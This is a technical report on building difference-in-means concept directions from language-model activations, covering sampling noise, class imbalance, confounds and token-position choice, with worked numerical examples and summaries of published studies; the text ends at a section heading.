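# Building concept directions from labelled activations: token positions, class balance, held-out data and norms

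## What a difference-in-means direction is and what it contains

A difference-in-means direction is a vector inside a language model that points from texts without some property towards texts with it. The property can be any concept for which someone can label examples, such as formality, truthfulness or refusal. To build the vector, a researcher runs both kinds of text through the model, averages the model's internal vectors for each kind, and subtracts the average for texts without the property from the average for texts with it. Researchers commonly use the result to measure how strongly a text expresses the concept, or to push the model's output towards or away from it. The subtraction produces a vector whatever the labels are, so most of the work is finding out what that vector contains.

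### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of, typically, a few thousand numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process these vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every token and adds something to it, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write one layer as two additions. With hᵢ for the vector at token i on entering the layer,

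h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ(next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP, a small neural network, then transforms each token's vector separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a vector inserted at one layer feeds into all the later ones.

In this report, an activation is the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. A text of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 640 activations. To build a direction, we choose a layer and either take one token's activation or average over several tokens, so that each text contributes a single vector x.

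### The formula

Let n₊ texts show the concept (the positive class) and n₋ texts lack it (the negative class). The direction is

d = (1/n₊) Σ xᵢ⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ xⱼ⁻

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the formula in this general form, which doesn't require matched texts or classes of equal size. For data without matched counterexamples, the paper also describes a fallback that subtracts the mean of the whole data set from the mean of the positive class. If positives make up a share π of the data, the overall mean is π times the positive mean plus (1 − π) times the negative mean. The fallback therefore equals (1 − π)d, which has the same direction as d but is shorter.

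The texts often come in contrast pairs, where the two texts match except for the concept. Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same d, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means.

### Scoring and steering

A text's score is the dot product x·d̂, where x is its activation and d̂ is the unit vector obtained by dividing d by its length. This score, called the projection, measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The usual measure of how well these scores separate the classes is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, if three formal messages score 4, 2 and 1, and two casual ones score 3 and 0, the formal message scores higher in four of the six formal–casual pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Chance is 0.5 and perfect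 separation is 1. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so neither the length of d nor the choice of a cut-off affects it.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, so x becomes x + αd. A positive α pushes the model towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) did this to Meta's Llama 2 chat models, adding the vector at every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model praised the idea with a sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. On multiple-choice questions, the effect varied by behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (accepting correction or change from developers) rose from 0.57 to 0.83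 with the vector added and fell to 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, both adding and subtracting the vector lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60 and 0.56 respectively.

### Where the method came from

The method took its present form in language models in 2023. Panickssery and colleagues name two predecessors from earlier that year. Turner and colleagues developed activation addition, which used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts in the small model GPT-2-XL, but it did not work consistently across behaviours. Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected attention heads along the line joining the mean activations for true and false answers. In contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues instead averaged the differences over hundreds of prompt pairs. They argued that averaging reduces noise and that subtracting matched prompts cancels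 whatever the two have in common.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the difference-in-means vector as a possible way that models represent truth. They took simple true and false statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", read the residual stream at the punctuation that ends each statement, and subtracted the false mean from the true mean. They then added the vector while the model judged statements about Spanish vocabulary, which the data used to build it did not cover. Their measure is 0 if the intervention has no effect and 1 if the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, adding the vector built from city statements scored 0.77, and subtracting it to make true statements look false scored 0.90.

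Nora Belrose gave a theoretical reason to prefer this vector in EleutherAI's blog post *diff in means*. Suppose the model computes some version of the concept with a linear rule β·x + α, where β is unknown, and this rule predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess does. Then β must have a positive dot product with the difference between the true class means. Otherwise the rule's average score would be no higher on positives than on negatives, and under the usual convex loss functions a constant would do at least as well. Conversely, any β with a positive dot product qualifies after rescaling and shifting, so the candidates fill a half-space. Pushing activations along the mean difference raises the score for every β in this half-space, while a push in any other direction lowers it for some β. In this sense the mean difference is worst-case optimal. The guarantee covers only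 the sign of the effect, which may be small because β may lie almost at right angles to the mean difference. It also applies to the true class means, whereas a builder has only sample averages.

### Logistic regression and principal components

Another candidate direction is the weight vector from logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear classifier. Marks and Tegmark explain why it can differ from the mean difference even without a confound. Suppose truth lies along one direction, and an unrelated feature, equally common among true and false statements, lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Variation in the unrelated feature then changes the scores along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce this effect, which improves the classification but turns the vector away from the truth direction. The mean difference still points along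 the truth direction, because the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes and cancels out. When both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ (the table of how the coordinates vary and co-vary), the logistic regression weights point along Σ⁻¹ times the mean difference.

Which vector is better depends on whether it is used for scoring or steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a range of directions between the covariance-adjusted vector and the plain mean difference, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. On held-out data, the best-scoring direction reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best-scoring direction moved the models' answers only 21 to 64% as far as the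 mean difference did when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well in the main runs, which Sadeghi and Becker attribute largely to using different texts for scoring and for steering. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar gap in the 13-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression trained on cities scored 0.13 and 0.19 on their two interventions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model the methods performed nearly equally.

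Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Some steering methods apply it to the differences within contrast pairs, where it can miss the concept entirely. Standard PCA first centres the data by subtracting their average, which here is d, so only the variation around d remains. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) describe the limiting case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus one fixed vector. Nothing then varies after centring, so there is no first component, while the mean recovers the fixed vector exactly. They also prove that the mean difference is the shift that minimises the average squared distance between negative activations and their positive partners, though this doesn't guarantee any particular effect on the model's output. In their steering tests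 on a Llama chat model, the mean difference gave the target answer a higher probability than PCA did on all seven behaviours, for instance 87.5% against 64.5% for refusal.

*Two bugs in repeng*, by bamdad, describes an extreme case in repeng, a code library for building steering vectors. When bamdad paired one fixed positive prompt with many different negative ones, the first principal component of the differences matched that of the negatives alone, with an absolute cosine of 1.000 at every layer. (The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Directions found this way from two halves of the data had a cosine of only about 0.1 to 0.4, against about 0.98 for difference-in-means. The bug report covers only this arrangement of prompts, not pairs in which both sides vary.

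### Concept, confounds and noise

Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the averages that the classes would have with unlimited texts from the same sources. The computed direction is then a sum:

d = δ + c + ε

Here δ is the difference due to the concept itself, c is the difference due to everything else that varies with the label, and ε is sampling noise, the error from using a finite number of texts. The true difference between the class means, μ₊ − μ₋, is δ + c. The calculation does not separate δ from c. If most of the formal texts concern work and most of the casual ones concern weekends, d contains a topic difference, and only changing the mix of texts in the classes will remove it.

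For comparison, Marks and Tegmark built a direction without truth labels, using nonfactual text whose last token was either very likely or rather unlikely. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this direction still scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the truth interventions. Truth and the probability of the text correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish vocabulary statements, which they suggest explains the result. A direction that mostly represents probability can therefore pass a causal test for truth when the two are correlated in the test data.

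### How large the noise is

The noise has a simple formula. Let e₊ be the error in the positive average. Averaging n₊ independent values divides their variance by n₊, so the error in coordinate j has variance (Σ₊)ⱼⱼ/n₊, where Σ₊ is the covariance matrix of the positive class. Adding up the coordinates gives E‖e₊‖² = tr(Σ₊)/n₊. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries, that is, the total variance. The negative class works the same way. Now set c aside, so that d = δ + e₊ − e₋, and expand the squared length:

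‖d‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖e₊‖² + ‖e₋‖² + 2δ·(e₊ − e₋) − 2e₊·e₋

The last two terms average to zero, because the errors have mean zero and the two classes are independent samples. What remains is

E‖d‖² = ‖δ‖² + tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋

If confounds are present, ‖δ + c‖² replaces ‖δ‖². The formula does not require the classes to share a covariance or be Gaussian. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, deal with the same excess in gene data, where there are far more measurements per sample than samples. They drop the terms in the squared distance that cause the excess, which leaves an unbiased estimate of the true squared gap. For concept directions, the excess makes the raw length of d overstate the true gap.

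With contrast pairs, the errors in the two class averages are no longer independent. Whatever both members of a pair share, such as topic or length, shifts both averages the same way and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The noise becomes tr(Σ_D)/n, where Σ_D is the covariance of the n pair differences.

How much the noise varies from sample to sample depends on how many dimensions share it. The effective dimension,

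k = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²),

is the number of equally varying dimensions that would match the spread of the activations. For 100 dimensions of variance 1 it is 100²/100 = 100. Add one more dimension with variance 100 and it drops to 200²/10,100, or about 4, since that single dimension now holds half the total variance. For Gaussian data the squared length of the noise has a relative standard deviation of √(2/k), about 14% at k = 100. With a high effective dimension the noise thus has a nearly predictable length, although its direction is random.

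### A running example

The calculations from here on use an invented data set of short messages, some formal ("I would be grateful for a reply by Friday") and some casual ("hey can u let me know by fri"). In both classes, the activations vary in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in each, and δ lies within those dimensions and has length 3. For now, the data set has no confounds.

With 50 messages per class, the noise adds 100/50 + 100/50 = 4 to the expected squared length of d. The total is 9 + 4 = 13, so d has a length of about 3.61. Because the noise spreads over 100 dimensions, hardly any of it falls along δ, and the component of d along δ stays near 3. The cosine between d and δ is therefore about 3/3.61 = 0.83, an angle of 34 degrees. With 500 messages per class, the noise adds only 0.4 and the cosine rises to 0.98.

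| Messages per class | Noise term | Expected ‖d‖² | Typical length | Cosine with δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 49 | 7.00 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 4 | 13 | 3.61 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 2 | 11 | 3.32 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 9.4 | 3.07 | 0.98 |

The smallest sample gives the longest vector, and most of that length is noise. Even if both classes had the same true mean, 50 messages per class would still give a vector with a length of about 2.

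A cosine of 0.83 between d and δ lowers the AUROC only slightly. If the activations are Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(g/√2), where g is the gap between the class averages along the direction, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Along δ, g is 3 and the AUROC is 0.98. Along d, built from 50 messages a class, g on new messages is 3 × 0.83 = 2.5 and the AUROC is 0.96. (It is higher on the messages used to build d, since d contains their particular noise.) Steering is affected more, because 4/13 of the added vector's squared length, or 31%, is unrelated to formality.

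The invented numbers are realistic in size. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) compared language directions built from the first 100 sentences of a multilingual collection with directions built from 1,000. For the language with the lowest agreement in each model, the cosine between the two directions, averaged over layers, ranged from about 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B to about 0.96 in the Aya models. The 1,000 sentences include the first 100, which raises the cosine somewhat. The formal and casual messages would give a cosine of 0.91 in a comparison with the same overlap.

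Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern on 36 behavioural data sets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Directions built from 5 to 30 samples varied widely from draw to draw, while those built from 200 to 500 had cosines above 0.99 with one another, again partly because the draws shared samples. When the researchers kept the samples fixed and changed the prompt style, for instance by adding an instruction or worked examples, the cosines between the resulting directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Each direction used 250 samples, enough to make sampling noise small, so most of that disagreement must come from what the prompts added to the two class means.

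## Balancing the two classes

Two classes can be out of balance in number, when one has more examples than the other, or in content, when they differ in topic, length or anything else besides the concept. Differences in content bias a difference-in-means direction, and collecting more of the same data doesn't remove the bias. Unequal numbers add noise to the direction but don't bias it. Researchers often discard examples from the larger class until the numbers match, which makes the direction less accurate.

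### Unequal numbers of examples

The average of a class estimates the same mean however many examples go into it, so the expected direction is μ₊ − μ₋ whatever the counts. Only the noise changes. If both classes have covariance Σ, the noise term derived earlier becomes

tr(Σ) × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

and the smaller class supplies most of it. Suppose the data set has 50 formal messages and 950 casual ones. The formal average contributes 100/50 = 2 and the casual average 100/950 = 0.105, for a total of 2.105. Two classes of 95 would be equally noisy, since 200/95 is also 2.105.

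*Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (Glasserman and Li, 2021) lists downsampling, or discarding examples from the larger class, among the common ways to handle unequal classes when training a classifier. Here, deleting 900 casual messages would balance the classes, but it would raise the noise from 2.1 to 4 and lower the typical cosine between d and δ from 0.90 to 0.83.

| Formal messages | Casual messages | Noise term | Cosine with δ |
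|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 4.00 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 950 | 2.11 | 0.90 |
| 50 | unlimited | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 950 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

Adding casual messages cannot reduce the noise from the 50 formal ones, so any further effort should go into finding formal messages. A researcher who has not yet labelled anything does best with classes of equal size if both have the same variance. If the variances differ, the noise is smallest when n₊/n₋ = √(tr Σ₊ / tr Σ₋), so a class with four times the variance of the other needs twice as many examples.

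### Where the threshold falls

Sorting messages into formal and casual, as opposed to ranking them, requires a cut-off. The obvious choice is the midpoint between the class averages: call a message formal if d·x exceeds d·(x̄₊ + x̄₋)/2, where x̄₊ and x̄₋ are the sample averages. Because d = x̄₊ − x̄₋, this cut-off equals (‖x̄₊‖² − ‖x̄₋‖²)/2. Sampling noise adds tr(Σ₊)/n₊ to the expected squared length of one average and tr(Σ₋)/n₋ to that of the other, so the cut-off is on average too high by

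(tr Σ₊/n₊ − tr Σ₋/n₋)/2

With 50 formal and 950 casual messages, the cut-off shifts by (2 − 0.105)/2, or about 0.95, towards the smaller class. Half the gap between the classes is 9/2 = 4.5 in the same units, so the cut-off lies 3.55 below the average score of new formal messages and 5.45 above that of new casual ones. If the activations are Gaussian, it misses about 14% of formal messages and wrongly flags about 5% of casual ones. A cut-off midway between the two averages would misclassify about 9% of each class.

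Ahmad and Pavlenko (2016) derive this shift and remove it in *A U-classifier for high-dimensional data under non-normality*. The squared length of a class average is the average dot product over all pairs of examples in the class, including each example paired with itself. The self-pairings cause the excess, so Ahmad and Pavlenko leave them out. *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data* (2010) describes an earlier adjustment to the midpoint rule. With spare labelled data, choosing the cut-off on examples not used to build d is simpler. Even with equal counts, the shift appears when one class varies more than the other.

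### Methods whose direction depends on the counts

With logistic regression, unequal counts can change the direction itself. Let π be the share of positives and f₊ and f₋ the probability densities of the two classes. The log-odds that a text with activation x is positive are

log(π/(1 − π)) + log(f₊(x)/f₋(x))

If the second term is linear in x, as it is for Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the counts change only the constant. Otherwise, the best linear fit depends on where most of the data lie. Glasserman and Li extended Owen's 2007 result on the case in which one class grows without bound while the other stays fixed. The constant goes to minus infinity, but the weights approach a finite limit. This limit depends on the whole distribution of the larger class, but only on the mean of the smaller class. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic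 Regression*, found that the variance of the random error around the limit also depends on the smaller class only through its mean.

If the majority class is Gaussian, logistic regression's direction approaches the inverse of that class's covariance times the mean difference as the imbalance grows. For example, suppose the mean difference is (1, 1), the positives have variances of 4 and 1 in the two coordinates, and the negatives have variances of 1 and 4. With equal counts, logistic regression points along (1, 1) by symmetry. With an overwhelming majority of negatives, it points along (1, 0.25), which is 31 degrees from (1, 1), and with an overwhelming majority of positives, it points along (0.25, 1). The expected difference-in-means direction is (1, 1) in all three cases.

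Principal component analysis on the pooled activations of both classes has a similar problem. The gap between the class means adds π(1 − π)‖δ‖² to the variance along δ. In the running example, this term is 2.25 for equal classes but only 0.43 when 5% of the messages are formal, so the total variance along δ drops from 3.25 to 1.43. If differences in message length produced a variance of 2 along another direction, the first component would represent formality in the equal data set and length in the unequal one.

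### Unequal composition

Now suppose that each text belongs to one of several groups k, which could be topics, length bands or answer labels, and that membership of group k shifts the activation by mₖ. Let p(k|+) and p(k|−) be the shares of group k in the positive and negative classes, and let a be a baseline common to all texts. The class means are

μ₊ = a + δ + Σₖ p(k|+) mₖ

μ₋ = a + Σₖ p(k|−) mₖ

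and subtracting gives

E[d] = δ + Σₖ (p(k|+) − p(k|−)) mₖ

The sum is the part of the confound c that comes from these groups. It is zero if every group has the same share in both classes, and the number of examples doesn't appear in it. (If the concept has a different effect in each group, δ is replaced by the average effect over the positive class's mix of groups.)

Suppose the formal and casual messages are about either work or weekends, and the mean activations for the two topics are 10 apart. If 70% of the formal messages and 30% of the casual ones are about work, the confound has length (0.7 − 0.3) × 10 = 4, compared with 3 for the concept vector δ. If the confound is at right angles to δ, the expected direction has length 5 and its cosine with δ is 3/5 = 0.6. With 50 messages per class, noise lowers the cosine to about 0.55, and adding more data with the same topic mix can't raise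 it above 0.6.

Along this direction, casual messages about work score on average 6.2 higher than formal messages about the weekend, with a standard deviation of 1 within each topic. The AUROC on new messages with the same topic mix is still 0.87, because the topic helps predict the label. It falls to 0.70 when both topics are equally common in both classes, and to 0.47, slightly below chance, when the mix is reversed. Scores along δ would give an AUROC of 0.98 on all three test sets.

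Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a topic confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topic clusters. Each concept's direction was its mean activation minus the average of all the class means. When about 90% of the examples came from one cluster, the direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, compared with 0.8 in the invented example. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines expression of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. It was 0.306 for the skewed direction and 0.565 with the natural mix of topics. Removing the topic component from the skewed direction raised the score to 0.583.

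The choice of labels can also make the two classes differ in composition. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built a validity direction from syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion). They grouped the syllogisms by the model's verdicts, and models tend to accept arguments whose conclusions are plausible, meaning true in the real world. Their accuracy figures imply that about two-thirds of the syllogisms that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B judged valid had plausible conclusions, compared with just over a third of those it judged invalid. This is close to the 70/30 split above.

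The validity direction had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 with a plausibility direction from a separate task. The unequal mix of plausible conclusions in the two classes probably explains only part of this similarity. When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned step by step before answering, the two classes contained nearly the same share of plausible conclusions. Yet across all the models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, the similarity did not differ significantly between prompting with and without step-by-step reasoning.

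A builder of concept directions should tabulate the class labels against each of the other attributes, which shows imbalances that separate totals can hide. Jung and van der Plas (2024), in *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*, trained a multilingual model to judge whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither. The three labels were equally common overall, as were French and English. But half of the French examples were entailments and a sixth were contradictions, while English had the opposite proportions. Training on this set instead of a fully balanced one reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 78.3%. It also made the language easier to identify from the model's internal vectors, with accuracy rising from about 62% to 93%.

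### Correcting the composition

Contrast pairs prevent the problem, because both members of a pair belong to the same group. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes the problem in image generation, where an age direction built from prompts about young women and old men also changed gender. Its remedy includes using a language model to write pairs that balance age and gender.

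Pairs take effort to write, and the rewriting can introduce other differences. For example, a formal version of a casual message is usually longer. Pairs also control only for the attributes their writer thought of. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions, using the same 100 topics for every emotion and 12 stories per topic. They still found that features unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores. To reduce this, they removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text from each vector, but expect that some confounds remain.

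For texts that already exist, a researcher can average within strata. This means taking the difference between the class means separately in each group and then averaging the differences with weights wₖ that add up to 1:

d = Σₖ wₖ (x̄ₖ₊ − x̄ₖ₋)

Each mₖ cancels within its own group. With 50 messages per class, the 70/30 example has 35 formal and 15 casual messages about work, and 15 formal and 35 casual messages about weekends. Weighting both topics equally gives a noise term of 4.8 and raises the cosine with δ from 0.55 to 0.81. Data without a topic difference gives 0.83.

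Reweighting gives the same answer. Each message in its class's more common topic gets a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, each message in the less common topic gets 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, and d is the difference between the weighted means. Reweighting extends more easily to several attributes at once, or to continuous ones such as length, but then requires estimating the weights. Jung and van der Plas applied the same kind of weights during training, separately for each language, and accuracy rose from 78.3% to 79.5%, recovering a little under half of the loss.

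Both corrections add noise when some combinations are rare. If the split were 48 to 2 in one class and 2 to 48 in the other, the noise term would be 26 and the cosine with δ would be only 0.51. Without a correction, the cosine would be lower still, at 0.30. If every formal message concerned work and every casual one concerned weekends, no weighting could separate formality from topic.

Another option is to estimate the confound's direction and project it out, as Xenos and colleagues did with topic. This also removes any part of the concept that lies along that direction. If δ were 60 degrees from the topic direction, removing the topic component would turn it by 30 degrees. Xenos and colleagues' own method doesn't need topic labels. It keeps the directions in which the target concept's activations vary or stand apart more than other concepts' activations do, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed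 data.

Filtering a data set can unbalance it, since the filter may affect the two classes differently. *Genesis Steering* (2026) tested selecting examples by membership scores, which estimate whether a text resembles the model's fine-tuning data. In Tülu-3-8B, the top-ranked examples gave vectors about as good as those from random subsets of the same size, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they gave worse vectors than the random subsets did.

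### When success coincides with an answer label

Subtracting the mean activation on wrong answers from the mean on right answers can fail to give a direction that improves a model's reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) show how this can happen in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct short logic problems to label as "entailment" or "contradiction". The model almost always answered "entailment" and identified none of the 4,957 contradictions in the data.

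One study built a correction from 100 contradiction problems that the model answered correctly when the prompt included worked examples, and 100 that it got wrong without them. The two classes were the same size and contained the same type of problem, but every success ended with the word "contradiction" and every failure with "entailment". In the formula for E[d], the share of the "contradiction" label is therefore 1 in one class and 0 in the other, so the direction includes the full difference between the labels.

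The vector raised accuracy on contradiction problems to 100%. Yuan and Vlachos then added it on 500 entailment problems, and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. Adding the vector only at the answer token produced the full improvement on contradictions, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning produced none. On three other benchmarks, adding a constant to the model's output score for the label matched the vector's accuracy. These results suggest that the vector changed the model's answer without improving its reasoning.

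Some details are less certain. The 40.4% result is for a steering strength of 1.5. According to the paper's text, no weaker setting fixes the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but its table of strengths reports perfect accuracy from 0.25 to 1.0. The discussion of a control experiment also describes the success class as mostly entailment problems. Under either description, the classes still nearly coincide with the answer labels.

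Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the answer labels within the success and failure classes, but they did not test this. Balancing them would require entailment problems that the model got wrong, and the model's error rate implies there are only about 30 of those among 11,427.

### Subtracting a pooled mean

Subtracting the mean of the whole data set from the positive mean, instead of subtracting the negative mean, gives (1 − π)d, where π is the share of positives and d is the difference between the class means. With two classes, π affects only the vector's length. If d has length 3, the vector has length 2.85 when 5% of the messages are formal, 1.5 when half are, and 0.15 when 95% are. Adding the raw vector to a model's activations would have a very different effect in each case, even though the messages come from the same sources.

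With more than two concepts, the choice of comparison set can also change the direction. Suppose formal messages are both polite and carefully edited, and the directions for politeness and editing are at right angles. A formality direction built by comparing formal messages with polite but hasty ones represents only editing, while one built by comparing them with careful but blunt ones represents only politeness. The two directions have a cosine of 0, although they use the same positive class.

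The same thing happens when Sofroniew and colleagues compute emotion vectors by subtracting the mean across emotions. The subtraction removes anything that all 171 emotions have in common, such as the general difference between emotional and neutral writing.

If a researcher pools the comparison texts, the concepts with the most examples have the most influence on the mean. Xenos and colleagues avoid this by giving every class mean equal weight. They also found that adding 5 to 10 concepts to a general negative class improved steering markedly, and that the score peaked at 20 and was lower at 50. The added concepts also changed the projection step of their method, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison mean.

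*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) uses a related choice for concepts with two opposite poles, such as sentiment. Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gives a direction towards positive sentiment. Subtracting the neutral mean from the average of both poles gives a direction towards sentiment in general. If the means of the two poles are μ₀ + s + v and μ₀ + s − v, where μ₀ is the neutral mean, the first calculation gives 2v and the second gives s. But if 70% of the texts in the pooled average are positive, the second gives s + 0.4v, so the general direction includes part of the positive one.

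### Measuring performance on unequal classes

Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one class is much larger than the other, because always guessing the larger class is usually right. The Llama model that found no contradictions still had an accuracy of 69.6%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was about 50%, the same as random guessing. AUROC is also unaffected by the class shares, since it compares one random positive with one random negative.

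Anyone who plans to use a direction as a detector also needs its precision, the share of flagged texts that are positive. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of positives among the texts the detector will run on. Suppose a detector catches 90% of positives and raises false alarms on 5% of negatives. On a test set with equal classes, its precision is 95%. Among 10,000 texts with a base rate of 1%, it catches 90 of the 100 positives but also flags 495 of the 9,900 negatives, so its precision is 90/585, or about 15%. Its accuracy on these texts is 95%, lower than the 99% a detector would get by never flagging anything.

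The AUROC covers all false-alarm rates, and when positives are rare, most of those rates are too high to be useful. Glasserman and Li therefore also measure the area under only part of the curve, such as the part with few false alarms. The direction built earlier from 50 messages per class has an AUROC of 0.96. With a cut-off that flags 1% of casual messages, it would catch about 57% of formal ones. If 1% of all messages were formal, only about 37% of the messages it flagged would be formal.

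## Choosing which token positions to average

A difference-in-means direction can change greatly depending on which token's activations are used to build it, even between neighbouring tokens. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, built difference-in-means directions for 512 concepts at each of four consecutive tokens. Average steering success was 49% with the best of the four tokens and 24% with the worst.

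### What each position can contain

In the layer equations given earlier, the vector at token i depends only on tokens 1 to i. Therefore, if the two texts in a contrast pair first differ at token 15, their activations are identical at the first 14 tokens in every layer. Many models also place a special start token before every text. No tokens precede it, so its activation is the same in every text and carries no information about the concept.

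The activation at a token also reflects the token itself, its place in the sequence and the model's prediction of the next token. The concept part δ and the confound part c can therefore both vary with position. If position i gets weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the expected direction is

E[d] = Σᵢ wᵢ (δᵢ + cᵢ)

Reading a single token puts all the weight on one position, while a mean weights every position equally. The mean works well when the δᵢ point in similar directions and the cᵢ are small or cancel out. If every δᵢ has length 3 but the direction in the second half of the text is at right angles to the direction in the first half, the average has length 2.1 and a cosine of only 0.71 with each direction.

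Averaging over positions where the concept hasn't appeared yet also weakens the direction. If the first half of each message gives no sign of whether it is formal, the concept part of the average has length 1.5 instead of 3. With 50 messages per class, the cosine with δ then drops from 0.83 to 0.60 if the noise stays the same, as it would when it comes mostly from topics that run through the whole message.

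### Reading a single token

Multiple-choice contrast pairs often repeat the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so their activations differ only at the answer token. The difference in activations includes the effect of the letters themselves, which cancels only if each letter is the positive answer equally often. The answer token suits directions meant to change which answer a model gives, but it is less suitable for changing how the model reaches the answer, as the logic problems of Yuan and Vlachos illustrate.

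For a statement or a short message, the final token is a natural choice, because the model has processed the whole text by then. Marks and Tegmark used the closing punctuation of each statement for this reason.

The last prompt token comes just before the model's response. Its activation suits properties of the request, such as whether it is harmful, and behaviour determined before the response starts, such as whether the model will refuse. In a chat model, this token is usually the same in every prompt, so it doesn't differ between classes. However, the model uses this activation to predict the first word of the response, so a refusal direction computed here may partly represent the difference between openings such as "Sorry" and "Sure".

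Chat templates mark the start of the response with a few tokens that are the same in every prompt, and the last prompt token is usually one of them. The template for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Davarmanesh and colleagues used for this comparison, places four such tokens after the user message: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline.

The data consisted of 400 prompts asking for the model's view of a general statement, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of them began with an instruction that activates the concept, for example to play someone who is afraid of marriage. The researchers added the resulting vectors at every token and in all layers but the first. They then asked the steered model five questions per concept, and GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the concept. The difference-in-means results were:

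| Concept class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Love of a place | 72.3% | 8.3% | 15.4% | 24.2% |
| Personas | 39.0% | 12.4% | 48.9% | 27.4% |
| Experts | 9.2% | 14.1% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| Moods | 53.9% | 80.8% | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| Average | 49.4% | 24.3% | 42.1% | 40.0% |

The opening marker has the highest average, but it is the best token by far for fears and the worst for experts and moods. The pattern was similar with recursive feature machines, a method that learns a direction by repeatedly training a nonlinear predictor. Its averages for the four tokens were 61.3%, 26.6%, 49.3% and 39.9%. These success rates are somewhat inflated because they use the best result for each question over several steering strengths. But the same rule applied to every token, so it is unlikely to explain gaps of 60 points.

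Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried choosing the token separately in each layer, taking the one with the highest attention to the added instruction in any of the prompts. This raised the difference-in-means average to 74.4%. Using the best single token for each concept class, chosen with hindsight, would have given 67.0%. Averaging the attention over prompts instead of taking the maximum lowered the result to 66.3%. The method requires an added instruction, so it doesn't apply to ordinary labelled texts.

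Choosing the token whose activations differed most between prompts with and without the instruction worked less well than the attention rule. The researchers suggest that such differences can come from features unrelated to the concept, such as position. In their data, the added instruction moves every later token further along the sequence.

### Averaging over the prompt or the response

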